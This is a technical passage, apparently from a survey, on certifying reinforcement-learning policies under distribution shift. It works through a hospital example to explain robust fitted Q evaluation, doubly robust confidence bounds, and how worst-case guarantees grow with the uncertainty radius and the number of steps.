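In the hospital, the final values are 43.3 events per 100 stays for a stable patient and 126.7 for a critical one. Take a row in which a stable patient becomes critical. Only 5% of stable patients do, so the threshold for the worst third is the value of staying stable, 43.3. The next state is 83.3 above the threshold, and doubling that distance gives a target of 2 + 0.8 × (43.3 + 2 × 83.3) = 170. The ordinary target would be 2 + 0.8 × 126.7 = 103.3. The four possible transitions give:

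| Transition | Share of rows from that state | Ordinary target | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable to stable | 95% | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Stable to critical | 5% | 103.3 | 170.0 |
| Critical to stable | 20% | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Critical to critical | 80% | 133.3 | 133.3 |

The pseudo-outcomes average 43.3 for stable patients and 126.7 for critical ones, so another round leaves both values unchanged. The target of 170 exceeds the highest possible total, 160, but this is harmless because only the averages matter. Capping the targets at 160 would lower the average for stable patients to 42.8 and make the policy look safer than it is, though capping the fitted values of $q$ at 160 is fine.

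### Why errors in the threshold matter little

The threshold $\beta$ is a nuisance function estimated by quantile regression, which is often inaccurate. But the CVaR is defined as a minimum over thresholds, and $\beta$ attains that minimum. A smooth function is flat near its minimum, so a small error in estimating $\beta$ hardly changes the CVaR.

Suppose that $v(s')$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 120, and that $\Lambda = 2$. The right threshold is 80, and the worst third averages 100. A more obvious estimator would add up the future costs above the threshold and divide by the third of rows that ought to be there. The two respond very differently to a wrong threshold:

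| Threshold | Minimisation formula | Obvious estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 101.25 | 118.75 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 101.25 | 78.75 |
| 100 | 105 | 55 |

With the minimisation formula, the error in the result is second order in the threshold error, so doubling the threshold error from 10 to 20 quadruples the error in the result, from 1.25 to 5. A wrong threshold also can't make the cost look too low, because no threshold can give a value below the minimum. The obvious estimator is off by about 20 when the threshold is off by 10, and it underestimates the cost when the threshold is too high.

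*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) compares the obvious and corrected estimators in a simulation with 25 state variables, 5,000 observations and four sequential decisions. At $\Lambda = 2$, the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value was 0.69 with the obvious estimator and 0.41 with the corrected one. The errors were 11 and 0.56 at $\Lambda = 5.25$, and 433 and 2.7 at $\Lambda = 15$. Larger values of $\Lambda$ push the threshold further into the tail, where it is harder to estimate. The simulation estimated the value of the best policy rather than a given one, but the threshold enters both calculations in the same way.

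The flatness argument requires future costs to have a smooth distribution. In the two-state hospital, future costs take only two values, and setting the threshold 10 too high for stable patients raises the CVaR by 8.5. The error is still on the safe side, and with so few states one can read the threshold directly from the logs.

### The total variation version

A total variation set needs a different target. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, apply the total variation dual to the future cost $v(s')$, with a radius $\rho$ around each next-state distribution. The dual involves a search over one number, $\eta$. The best $\eta$ differs from one state and action to the next, and a separate search for each would be hopeless when there are millions. Panaganti and colleagues replace all these searches with one regression. They fit a function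 $g(s,a)$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max\big(v(s_i'),\,g(s_i,a_i)\big) - \rho\, g(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

Since $g$ can take a different value for every state and action, minimising the average also finds the best $\eta$ for each pair. A second regression then predicts $c + \gamma[\max(v(s'),g) + \rho(v_{\max}-g)]$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest future cost of any state. The two algorithms are similar because the best $g$ is also a quantile, the level below which a fraction $\rho$ of future costs lie.

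The new difficulty is computing $v_{\max}$, because finding the worst state requires searching every state, including those that never appear in the logs. Panaganti and colleagues assume a *fail-state* that earns no reward and is impossible to leave, such as a robot that has fallen over and cannot get up. In cost terms, this state incurs the highest possible cost forever, so it is the worst state and its value is known in advance.

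This assumption can make a certificate looser. With a radius of 0.05 in the hospital, the worst case is 40 events per 100 stays if patients can do no worse than become critical. It rises to 47.5, just under the limit of 50, if up to 5% of patients a day can instead enter a fail-state worth 160.

Panaganti and colleagues' algorithm learns a policy, so its update uses the value of the best action in the next state. Averaging over the target policy's actions instead would make it an evaluation method, but their error bound applies only to the policy the algorithm learns.

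### The same update from hidden confounding

The logs can mislead even if the environment never changes. Suppose doctors notice signs of distress that nobody records and give a drug mostly to patients who show them. The next states logged after the drug then describe sicker patients than a policy that ignores distress would treat. Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that knowing the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. If the doctors chose an action with overall probability $p$ in some state, then each true transition probability is the logged one multiplied by a number between

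$$p + \frac{1-p}{\Lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p + \Lambda(1-p).$$

The worst case is again a mixture of the mean and the CVaR at level $1/(1+\Lambda)$, except that the mean gets weight $p + (1-p)/\Lambda$ instead of $1/\Lambda$. If doctors always chose the action, $p$ is 1 and there is no uncertainty, because a hidden factor cannot have influenced a choice that never varied. If they chose it half the time and $\Lambda = 2$, the limits are 0.75 and 1.5, and the hospital's worst case is 33.7 events per 100 stays.

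A factor of 2 on the odds of treatment is therefore a weaker assumption about transitions than a factor of 2 on the transitions themselves. It also protects against a different problem, since the 33.7 covers a misleading log from the first hospital but not a move to a second one. Covering both requires multiplying the limits, which allows a transition to be up to three times as common as in the logs.

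The method assumes that the hidden factor depends on the past only through the recorded state, as with the rectangular sets. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that, under some further conditions, this assumption implies that the recorded states form a Markov process. This can be tested by checking whether yesterday's state improves a prediction of tomorrow's when today's is already known. If it does, one can add yesterday's state to today's, although each addition makes similar rows rarer. When the hidden factor is a lasting trait such as socioeconomic status, which the records seldom capture, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method and recommend measuring more variables.

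### Penalties, linear models and learned policies

Some newer methods replace the uncertainty set with a penalty. The adversary may choose any next-state distribution but pays $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence from the logged one. With a KL penalty, the update becomes

$$q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{v(s')/\lambda}\big],$$

which needs no threshold and no search. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, set out both versions side by side for problems with finitely many states.

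A penalised value can be lower than the worst-case cost because the penalty is subtracted from it. If every transition in the uncertainty set is within a KL radius $\delta$, adding back the largest possible total penalty, $\gamma\lambda\delta/(1-\gamma)$, gives a valid upper bound. In the hospital example, with a radius of 0.021 and $\lambda = 110$, the penalised value is 32.7 events per 100 stays, and adding back 9.1 gives a bound of 41.8. This is only 0.1 above the exact worst case over the KL set, 41.7, whereas reporting 32.7 as the worst case would seriously understate it, by 9.0 events per 100 stays.

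Other papers assume a linear structure. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the factor model, in which each transition blends a few unknown distributions in known proportions. For any $v$, the worst-case $q$ is then a linear function of the proportions. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) combines this structure with a penalty and warns that the search over the dual variable can be numerically unstable for some divergences.

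*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies its KL penalty to changes in the policy, not to transitions. The method takes the worst case over several transition models fitted to the same logs. These models disagree where data are scarce, so the method protects against a small sample much more than against a changed environment.

Each logged transition records only one next state, so Huang and colleagues fit a generative model to the logged transitions and draw as many next states from it as they need. Their algorithm evaluates its current policy in every round, but to choose where to evaluate it, the algorithm runs the policy in the logged environment, which isn't possible when a policy must be certified before it runs at all.

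Most of this work is about finding a good policy:

| Work | Limit on the shift | Evaluates or learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | Density ratio | Evaluates a given policy |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Density ratio, from hidden confounding | Either |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Total variation | Learns from logs |
| *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* | Penalty, linear model | Learns from logs |
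| Lin and colleagues | Several fitted models | Learns from logs |
| He and colleagues | Set or penalty | Learns by new interaction |
| Gu and colleagues | Set or penalty, linear model | Learns by new interaction |
| Huang and colleagues | Four kinds of set | Evaluates each policy on the way to a better one |

Several of the learning papers include the equations for a fixed policy, so their updates are usually easy to adapt to evaluation, but their guarantees do not automatically carry over.

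### Completeness

RobustFQE works only if its function class can represent the regression target in each round. The formal condition, *completeness*, is that applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Bennett and colleagues point out that without completeness, fitted Q methods can diverge or converge to a wrong answer.

A function class can satisfy this condition for the ordinary operator but fail it for the robust one. Suppose the state is a severity score $x$, and the next score is normally distributed with mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x}$. If the future cost is $v(x') = x'$, its ordinary average is $x$, which is linear, but its worst-case average with $\Lambda = 2$ is about $x + 0.55\sqrt{x}$, which is not. The worst case depends on how spread out the next states are, so a model that was adequate for ordinary evaluation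 may be too simple for robust evaluation.

A richer function class doesn't always help, because completeness must then hold for every added function too. The linear models above satisfy completeness by construction if they describe the transitions correctly. If completeness holds only approximately, the misfit enters the error bound the same way regression error does. Earlier proofs required completeness to hold for every possible threshold, but Bennett and colleagues require it only for the correct one, because errors in the threshold have only a second-order effect.

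### Coverage in the worst-case environment

The logs must also contain enough of the states that the policy would visit in the worst-case environment. The error bound measures this with a number $C$, the largest ratio between the share of time spent in a state under the worst case and that state's share of the logs. (The theorem as printed divides by the distribution of starting states, but the proof needs the distribution of the logs.)

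In ordinary evaluation, logs from the target policy itself have perfect coverage, with $C = 1$, but in robust evaluation they may not. Patients in the hospital spend 10% of their days in critical condition in the logs and 22% in the worst case, so $C$ is 2.2 even though the policy is the same. That is harmless, but the ratio can double with every further step. Suppose patients reach some dangerous state only by deteriorating three days in a row, with a probability of 5% each day in the logs and 10% in the worst case. One patient in 8,000 then reaches that state in the logs and one in 1,000 in the worst case. A log of 10,000 stays would contain about one such patient, so the estimated cost of that state would depend on a single case.

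He and colleagues prove that if a ratio of this kind is unbounded, learning a robust policy can take exponentially many interactions with the logged environment. Their theorem concerns learning, not evaluation, but the same rare states cause difficulty in both.

Panaganti and colleagues need the logs to cover only the states that policies reach in the logged environment. As He and colleagues explain, assumptions like the fail-state make this possible because they fix the direction of the worst shift in advance. The adversary sends patients to a state whose cost is already known, so the logs need no data from that state. Without a fail-state, the adversary in a total variation set can move patients into states that the logs never contain, which makes $C$ infinite.

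One can check for poor coverage before trusting the result. In the density-ratio version, the worst case makes a transition $\Lambda$ times as common if the next state is above the threshold, and $1/\Lambda$ times as common if it is below. Weighting the logged transitions this way shows which states become more common, and one can then count the rows for each. The check depends on the fitted thresholds and cannot reveal states that are missing from the logs.

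### The error bound

Bennett and colleagues state their bound for the average cost per step, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1. With high probability, the error in the estimated worst case is at most a constant times

$$\gamma^M + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_n + \mathrm{err}_\beta^2\Big).$$

The term $\gamma^M$ is the error remaining from the starting guess. (A lemma in the proof gives the weaker $\gamma^{M/2}$.) The threshold error $\mathrm{err}_\beta$ enters only as a square, so it only needs to shrink like $n^{-1/4}$ for its contribution to shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The regression error $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for simple models but can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$ for very flexible ones. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Bennett and colleagues' efficient estimator makes the result much less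 sensitive to this error.

The bound on the daily rate grows faster than its factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the average length of a stay. The regression has to predict total costs, whose range also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and for simple models $\varepsilon_n$ grows in proportion. If the average stay doubles from five days to ten, the bound becomes about four times as large, and returning it to its original size takes about 16 times as many rows. The number of rounds needed also roughly doubles, which leaves fewer rows for each.

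For the total reward of a learned policy, Panaganti and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants. Its sampling term is

$$\frac{16}{\rho\,(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are the numbers of candidate functions for $q$ and $g$, and $1-2\delta$ is the confidence level. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, and with so few candidates that the logarithm is only 10, bringing this term down to one fifth of the largest possible total reward would take almost 300 billion transitions. The factor $1/\rho$ even makes the bound worse as the set shrinks towards the logged environment, where the problem is easiest. It comes from letting $g$ take values up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$. In the dual formula of Huang and colleagues, a search up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ is enough, so the factor is probably avoidable.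 Bounds like these show how the error grows with longer stays and poorer coverage, but they are far too loose to serve as the safety margin in a certificate.

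## Adding a confidence bound to the worst case

An estimate of the worst-case cost can be too low. Suppose a policy's true worst case is 11%, above the limit of 10%, and the estimate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The estimate would then fall below 10% for about one log in four, and the policy would pass. A certificate therefore needs an upper confidence bound on the worst case.

Robust fitted Q evaluation (RobustFQE) doesn't supply a confidence bound on the worst case. The usual method is to add a multiple of the standard error to the estimate, which works if the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true value. But RobustFQE averages fitted values, so any error in the fitted function directly affects the estimate. If the regression is flexible, its bias can shrink more slowly than the standard error as the amount of data grows, and the resulting interval may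 miss the true value.

Bennett and colleagues correct the fitted function with the logged data, much as a doubly robust estimator corrects an outcome model. The correction requires weights that make the logged rows representative of the worst-case environment.

### Visits in an environment nobody has logged

Under a density-ratio bound, the worst case multiplies the probability of each logged transition by a factor $\xi(s,a,s')$. This factor is $\Lambda$ for next states above the threshold $\beta(s,a)$ and $1/\Lambda$ for those below it. For next states at the threshold, it is whatever makes the probabilities add to 1. In the two-state hospital with $\Lambda = 2$, the factor is 2 for a stable patient who becomes critical and 0.947 for one who stays stable.

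The weight on a row also depends on how often the policy would reach that row's state. The *worst-case visitation ratio* is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\text{share of time the target policy spends in } (s,a) \text{ in the worst case}}{\text{share of logged rows with } (s,a)} .$$

If the target policy produced the hospital's logs, 90% of rows are stable days and 10% are critical. In the worst case the shares are 77.8% and 22.2%, so $w$ is 0.86 for stable days and 2.22 for critical ones.

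Without a log from the worst-case environment, one can't count these visits, but one can solve for them. For every function $f$ of state and action, the ratio must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[w\, f(s,a)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\big[f(s_1,\pi)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[w\,\xi\, f(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the target policy's actions and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. This is the balance equation for visited states, rewritten as averages over the log. The left side averages $f$ over all worst-case visits. The right side splits the same visits into those at the start of a sequence and those that follow an earlier visit.

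For the hospital, two choices of $f$ are enough to find $w_S$ and $w_C$, where $S$ means stable and $C$ means critical. Setting $f = 1$ everywhere gives $0.9\,w_S + 0.1\,w_C = 1$. Setting $f = 1$ only for critical days gives $0.1\,w_C = 0.072\,(w_S + w_C)$. The solution is $w_S \approx 0.86$ and $w_C \approx 2.22$.

With many states, checking every $f$ is impossible. Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, RobustMIL, turns the search into a game in which one player chooses $w$ and the other chooses the $f$ for which the two sides differ most, with a penalty on large values of $f$. The algorithm doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, because $w$ already includes the ratio between the two policies. It needs a class of candidate ratios that contains the true one, and a class of functions $f$ rich enough to expose any error. It also takes $\xi$ from the fitted thresholds, and here an error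 in the threshold has a first-order effect.

### The corrected estimator

The full procedure is:

1. By cross-fitting, estimate $\hat q$ and $\hat\beta$ with RobustFQE, and $\hat w$ with RobustMIL.
2. For each row, use the functions fitted without it to compute

$$\psi_i = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\big[\hat v(s_1)\big] + \hat w(s_i,a_i)\,\big(y_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the row's pseudo-outcome from robust fitted Q evaluation.

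3. Average $\psi_i$ over all rows to get $\hat V$, the estimated worst-case cost per step.

The first term of $\psi_i$ is the estimate RobustFQE would give on its own. (The printed theorem has the unknown true value here, but the proofs use the fitted one.) The difference $y_i - \hat q$ is how much worse the row turned out than the fitted function predicted. The ratio $\hat w$ gives this difference more weight if the policy would often be in that state in the worst case.

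Suppose the regression estimates the hospital's future costs at 40 events per 100 stays for stable patients and 110 for critical ones, when the true values are 43.3 and 126.7. The first term is 0.2 × 40 = 8.0% per day, but the true worst case is 8.67%. In the log, the pseudo-outcomes average 39.6 for stable patients and 114.4 for critical ones, so they differ from the regression's estimates by −0.4 and +4.4 on average. Weighting these differences by the worst-case shares of 77.8% and 22.2% gives a correction of 0.67 points, which removes the error. If $\hat w$ is slightly off and gives critical days a 20% share instead of 22.2%, the total is 8.56%, and about a sixth of the original error remains.

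### The 95% bound and its conditions

Bennett and colleagues show that the error of $\hat V$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \mathrm{err}_w\,\mathrm{err}_q + \mathrm{err}_{q,\infty}^2 + \mathrm{err}_{\beta,\infty}^2 ,$$

where $\infty$ marks the largest error over all states and actions, and the others are typical errors. (The error in $w$ counts only to the extent that it upsets the balance equation.) The estimate is asymptotically normal if $\mathrm{err}_w$ and $\mathrm{err}_q$ both go to zero, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and the largest errors in $q$ and $\beta$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The proof also implies a version with typical errors in place of the largest ones, but then those in $q$ and $\beta$ must shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$.

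The third term makes this weaker than ordinary double robustness. Even a perfect $w$ can't fully compensate for a poor $q$, because $q$ also determines which next states lie above the threshold.

Under these conditions, no regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the worst-case cost is

$$\hat V + 1.64\,\widehat{\mathrm{se}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{se}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\psi_i - \hat V\big)^2}.$$

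For simplicity, Bennett and colleagues assume that the average cost of each action in each state is known. With known harm rates of 2% and 32% for the hospital's two conditions, 10,000 rows give a standard error of 0.26 points and a bound of 9.1%. If the harm rates must also be estimated from the log, the standard error is 0.43 points and the bound is 9.4%, so the policy passes in both cases. With 1,000 rows and unknown harm rates, the bound is 10.9% and the policy fails, although its true worst case is 8.67%.

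Critical days make up a tenth of the log but contribute 62% of the variance when the harm rates are unknown. For the same reason, estimating the worst case as precisely as the ordinary 5% rate takes about three times as many rows.

The theory assumes independent rows, but a hospital's log contains many consecutive days from the same patient. This dependence may not matter much. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the terms of the ordinary doubly robust estimator behave much like independent ones if the process is Markov and the nuisance functions converge fast enough. The same reasoning should apply here, since $y_i - q$ averages zero given the current state and action, whatever happened on earlier days. The reasoning fails if patients have lasting traits that the state doesn't record. Keeping all of a patient's rows in the same part of the split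 is also safer.

### When wrong nuisance functions still give a valid bound

Bennett and colleagues prove that, in two situations, errors in the nuisance functions can make the estimate converge to a number that is too high but never too low.

In the first case, $q$ is correct, but $\beta$ and $w$ may both be wrong. The right threshold minimises the average pseudo-outcome, so a wrong one can only raise it. The average surprise is then zero or positive in every state, and so is the correction if $\hat w$ is never negative. For example, if the threshold for stable patients is 53.3 instead of 43.3 and everything else is right, the estimate becomes 11.3%. This is a valid bound on 8.67%, but a policy that should pass would fail.

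In the second situation, $q$ is wrong only because $\beta$ is wrong. The regression has converged exactly to the solution of the Bellman equation that uses the wrong threshold. That solution is never below the true worst case, and the correction averages zero for any $w$. With the same wrong threshold, the estimate is 9.8%.

Neither result covers a regression that fits badly. For example, if the fitted values are again 40 and 110, and $\hat w$ is 1 everywhere because RobustMIL failed to find the worst-case visits, the estimate is 8.1%, which is too low. The guarantee is useful because thresholds and visitation ratios are hard to estimate, but anyone relying on it still needs a good reason to trust $q$.

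### A test on a one-dimensional control task

Bennett and colleagues tested the estimator on a simulated task whose state $s$ is a number between 0 and 5. Each step costs $s^2/26$, plus $1/26$ for using a control action that tends to push the state towards zero. The target policy uses the control whenever the state is at least 2. The logging policy has a threshold of 1.5 instead and follows that rule 95% of the time. A higher state is always worse, so the researchers could work out the worst-case transitions by hand and simulate the true worst-case cost.

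Each of ten replications had 20,000 transitions, half for fitting the nuisance functions and half for the final estimate. The mean squared errors were:

| Λ | RobustFQE alone | Visitation ratio alone | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 | 0.002722 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.004053 | 0.003584 | 0.003244 |
| 4 | 0.009799 | 0.013862 | 0.008721 |
| 8 | 0.006247 | 0.052643 | 0.005713 |

The combined estimator had the lowest error every time. At $\Lambda = 1$, which is ordinary evaluation, it reduced RobustFQE's error by a factor of almost 50. At the other values it reduced the error by 9% to 20%, which is small compared with the variation between replications. The typical error at those values was 6 to 9 percentage points of the cost range, more than the margin in the running example.

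Most of that error seems to be bias. At $\Lambda = 2$, the standard deviation of the combined estimator's squared error was about a fifth of its mean, whereas it would have been larger than the mean if the estimates had scattered randomly around the true value. Bennett and colleagues report that all the estimates were valid, so the bias was in the conservative direction. An upper bound built on these estimates would probably have held, but because of the bias rather than an accurate standard error.

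I am less comfortable with how the researchers chose among repeated fits. They fitted the nuisance functions five times on each data set and kept the 80th percentile of the five reward estimates, because poor optimisation tends to make the estimates too pessimistic. For costs, this means choosing a value near the low end of the five. That is safe only if the fitting errors are pessimistic, which a user with real data couldn't check.

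The experiment also didn't measure how often the 95% bound exceeded the true worst case. Ten replications would have been too few, since a bound that holds only 75% of the time still has a 6% chance of holding in all ten. The rows were ten steps apart, which makes them closer to independent than hospital records. The experiment also used a single split instead of cross-fitting. A second experiment, on simulated sepsis treatment, has no known worst case to compare the bound with when $\Lambda$ is above 1.

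### Asymptotic and finite-sample bounds

A margin of 1.64 standard errors gives 95% confidence only in the limit of a large log. A finite-sample bound holds at every sample size but is usually much looser. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) prove both kinds of result for problems with finitely many states and actions, where a simulator supplies $n$ next states for every state-action pair.

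In the hospital example with a total variation radius of 0.05 and known harm rates, the worst case is 8% per day. A margin of one percentage point requires about 360 next states from each of the two conditions under the normal approximation, but about four billion under the finite-sample theorem. The theorem requires more because it has to cover every possible problem of this size, including far less favorable ones.

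A finite-sample bound designed for one small problem can be much better. In the density-ratio version of the hospital, the worst case depends on only two unknown probabilities, and it rises if stable patients deteriorate more often or critical patients recover less often. We can therefore take exact binomial confidence limits for both, at 97.5% each, and compute the worst case from the less favourable ends. With 10,000 rows this gives 9.3%, compared with 9.1% from the normal approximation. I would use the exact limits for a problem this small, but they are useless when the state includes a dozen continuous measurements, because almost every state then appears only once.

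The binomial limits amount to a second uncertainty set, which covers sampling error instead of a change of environment. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a set to obtain a confidence bound on a policy's reward in the logged environment. The bound's failure probability decays roughly as $e^{-\rho T}$, where $\rho$ is the set's radius and $T$ is the number of observations. The radius can therefore shrink as the log grows, unlike a radius that covers a move to another hospital.

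Yang and colleagues also tested their normal approximation on random problems with 20 states and 10 actions. The intervals' coverage approached 95% as the number of samples grew, and larger radii seemed to give longer intervals. The intervals were for the best policy's value, but the theorem also covers any fixed policy. For one s-rectangular set, which limits the total absolute change in the probabilities, they could not establish normality because the robust Bellman operator is not differentiable everywhere.

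### Newer work on inference

*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) extends the two-regression method of Kallus and colleagues to pricing, where the action is a continuous number. It covers only single decisions.

For sequential decisions, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, replace the search for the worst case with an approximation for a small KL radius $\delta$. When $v$ measures cost, the worst-case average of $v(s')$ is roughly its ordinary average plus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations. They prove that their estimate is asymptotically normal, and in an inventory problem the theoretical 95% region contained 92.8% of 1,000 simulated estimates.

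That region surrounds the approximate worst case, not the exact one. For the hospital, at a radius of 0.021, the approximation gives 40.7 events per 100 stays, while the exact value is 41.7. The approximation understates the worst case, which is unsafe, and more data won't remove the error. Adding Wang and Zhang's limit on the approximation error would make the bound valid again, but would raise it by 6.8 events per 100 stays. Their method also needs a simulator and concerns the best policy rather than a given one. They say that practical use still requires a way to estimate the covariance.

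A *bootstrap* replaces the normal approximation with simulation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities from the log, simulate many new logs from them, and repeat the evaluation on each. The spread of the results shows how far the original estimate may be from the truth. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (2026) reports that intervals of this type did substantially better than those based on the normal approximation in a coverage study with 1,000 repetitions on RiverSwim, a small benchmark problem. The normal approximation can therefore be poor even when the environment stays the same, which is a reason to be careful with the 1.64 standard errors.

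Both bootstrap papers cover only the logged environment, but one could compute the worst-case cost instead of the ordinary cost on each simulated log. This should give valid intervals in large samples when the worst case changes smoothly with the transition probabilities, as in Yang and colleagues' normality theorem. Neither bootstrap paper proves this.

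## How quickly the guarantee stops being informative

More data narrows the confidence margin around the worst-case cost but doesn't change the worst-case cost itself, which depends on the radius of the uncertainty set and, for sequences, on the number of steps. If either is large enough, the bound can reach the highest possible cost. Such a bound is *vacuous* because it would hold without any data. A bound usually becomes useless well before that. In the running example, the policy fails certification once its bound exceeds 10%.

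### Growth with the radius

For a single decision under KL, the growth rate follows from the dual formula. When $\alpha$ is large,

$$\alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{2\alpha}.$$

Adding $\alpha\delta$ and minimising over $\alpha$ gives $\alpha = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(C)/(2\delta)}$, so the worst case is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(C)} .$$

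Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves this expansion and derives the next term, $\delta\,\kappa_3/(3\,\mathrm{Var}(C))$. Here $\kappa_3$ is the average of $(C-\mathbb{E}[C])^3$, which is positive when high costs are rare. For a logged harm rate of 5%, the approximations compare with the exact worst case as follows:

| KL radius (nats) | Square-root formula | With Lam's next term | Exact |
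|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 14.7% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 36% | 66% | 56% |
| 3.0 | 58% | 148% | 100% |

Because of the square root, the bound rises fastest when the radius is small. The first 0.001 nats adds one percentage point to the bound, but once the bound is at 10%, another 0.001 adds only 0.13 points. In the simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, worst-case rewards also fell fastest at small radii.

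Total variation and density-ratio bounds grow linearly at first. In the running example, each 0.01 of total variation adds one point to the bound, and each unit of $\Lambda$ adds five points until $\Lambda$ reaches 19.

The KL bound reaches the maximum cost at a finite radius if that cost has positive probability. Consider the environment that contains only the cases with maximum cost, in their logged proportions. Every such case has become $1/P(\text{maximum cost})$ times as common, so the environment's divergence from the logs is

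$$\delta = -\log P(\text{maximum cost}),$$

which is 3.0 nats for a 5% event. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the worst case equals the maximum exactly when the radius is at least this large. The corresponding chi-square radius is 19, and the total variation radius is 0.95. A density-ratio bound never gets there with a finite $\Lambda$, although it gives 95% at $\Lambda = 19$ and 99% at $\Lambda = 100$.

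Hu and Hong also match a radius of 3.0 nats to a standard cautious way of requiring that a limit hold in 95% of cases. This does not justify using 3.0 nats for an average cost, because the bound would be vacuous for any harm with a logged rate of 5% or more.

A bound can have a small standard error and still be uninformative. Blanchet and colleagues prove that once the radius passes the saturation point, the estimation error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The estimate becomes very precise because it no longer depends on how common harm is.

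When costs are unbounded, allowing even a tiny shift can make the guarantee uninformative. Hu and Hong show that if the cost has a heavy upper tail, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{C/\alpha}]$ is infinite for every $\alpha$, the KL worst case is infinite at every positive radius. The total-variation worst case is too. Hospital bills might well have such a tail. Capping the cost avoids the problem, as does counting harmful events instead of adding up bills. Bounding the density ratio by $\Lambda$ also keeps the worst case finite, because for a non-negative cost it is at most $\Lambda$ times the logged average.

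### A hundred steps with a 0.1% chance of failure

Suppose a policy makes 100 decisions in a row, and each has a 0.1% chance of a failure that ends the sequence. The chance of failure over the whole sequence is $1 - 0.999^{100} = 9.5\%$, just under a limit of 10%. If the adversary can raise the chance per step to $q$, the worst case is $1-(1-q)^{100}$:

| What may change at each step | Worst chance per step | Over 100 steps | Longest sequence under 10% |
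|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 9.5% | 105 steps |
| Density ratio, Λ = 2 | 0.2% | 18% | 52 steps |
| Density ratio, Λ = 4 | 0.4% | 33% | 26 steps |
| KL radius 0.01 | 0.82% | 56% | 12 steps |
| Total variation 0.01 | 1.1% | 67% | 9 steps |

In the one-decision example, a KL radius of 0.01 allowed a 5% probability to rise only to 8.4%. Here, the same radius allows failure to become eight times as likely at every step, because even a large relative change in the probability of a very rare event adds little KL divergence.

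The sets also differ in how much a lower logged risk reduces the bound. Under the density-ratio bound, the worst case is at most $\Lambda$ times the logged risk, so halving the logged risk roughly halves the bound. Under total variation, the adversary adds one percentage point per step regardless of the logged risk, so even a policy that could never fail in the logged environment would have a worst case of 63%. KL lies between the two. If the logged chance of failure per step were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the KL bound would still be about 15%.

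Lam extends the square-root formula to $T$ steps that are independent draws from one distribution, all shifted in the same way. If $C$ is now the cost of the whole sequence and $\delta$ the radius for each step, the worst case is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(g(X)\big)}, \qquad g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[C \mid X_t = x\big].$$

The function $g$ adds up the effect of each step on the final cost. In the example, its standard deviation is 2.86, compared with 0.29 for the final outcome. The ratio is close to $\sqrt{100}$ because 100 steps, each with a small radius, together have roughly the same effect as one large radius on the whole sequence. At $\delta = 0.01$ the formula gives 50%, and the exact value is 56%.

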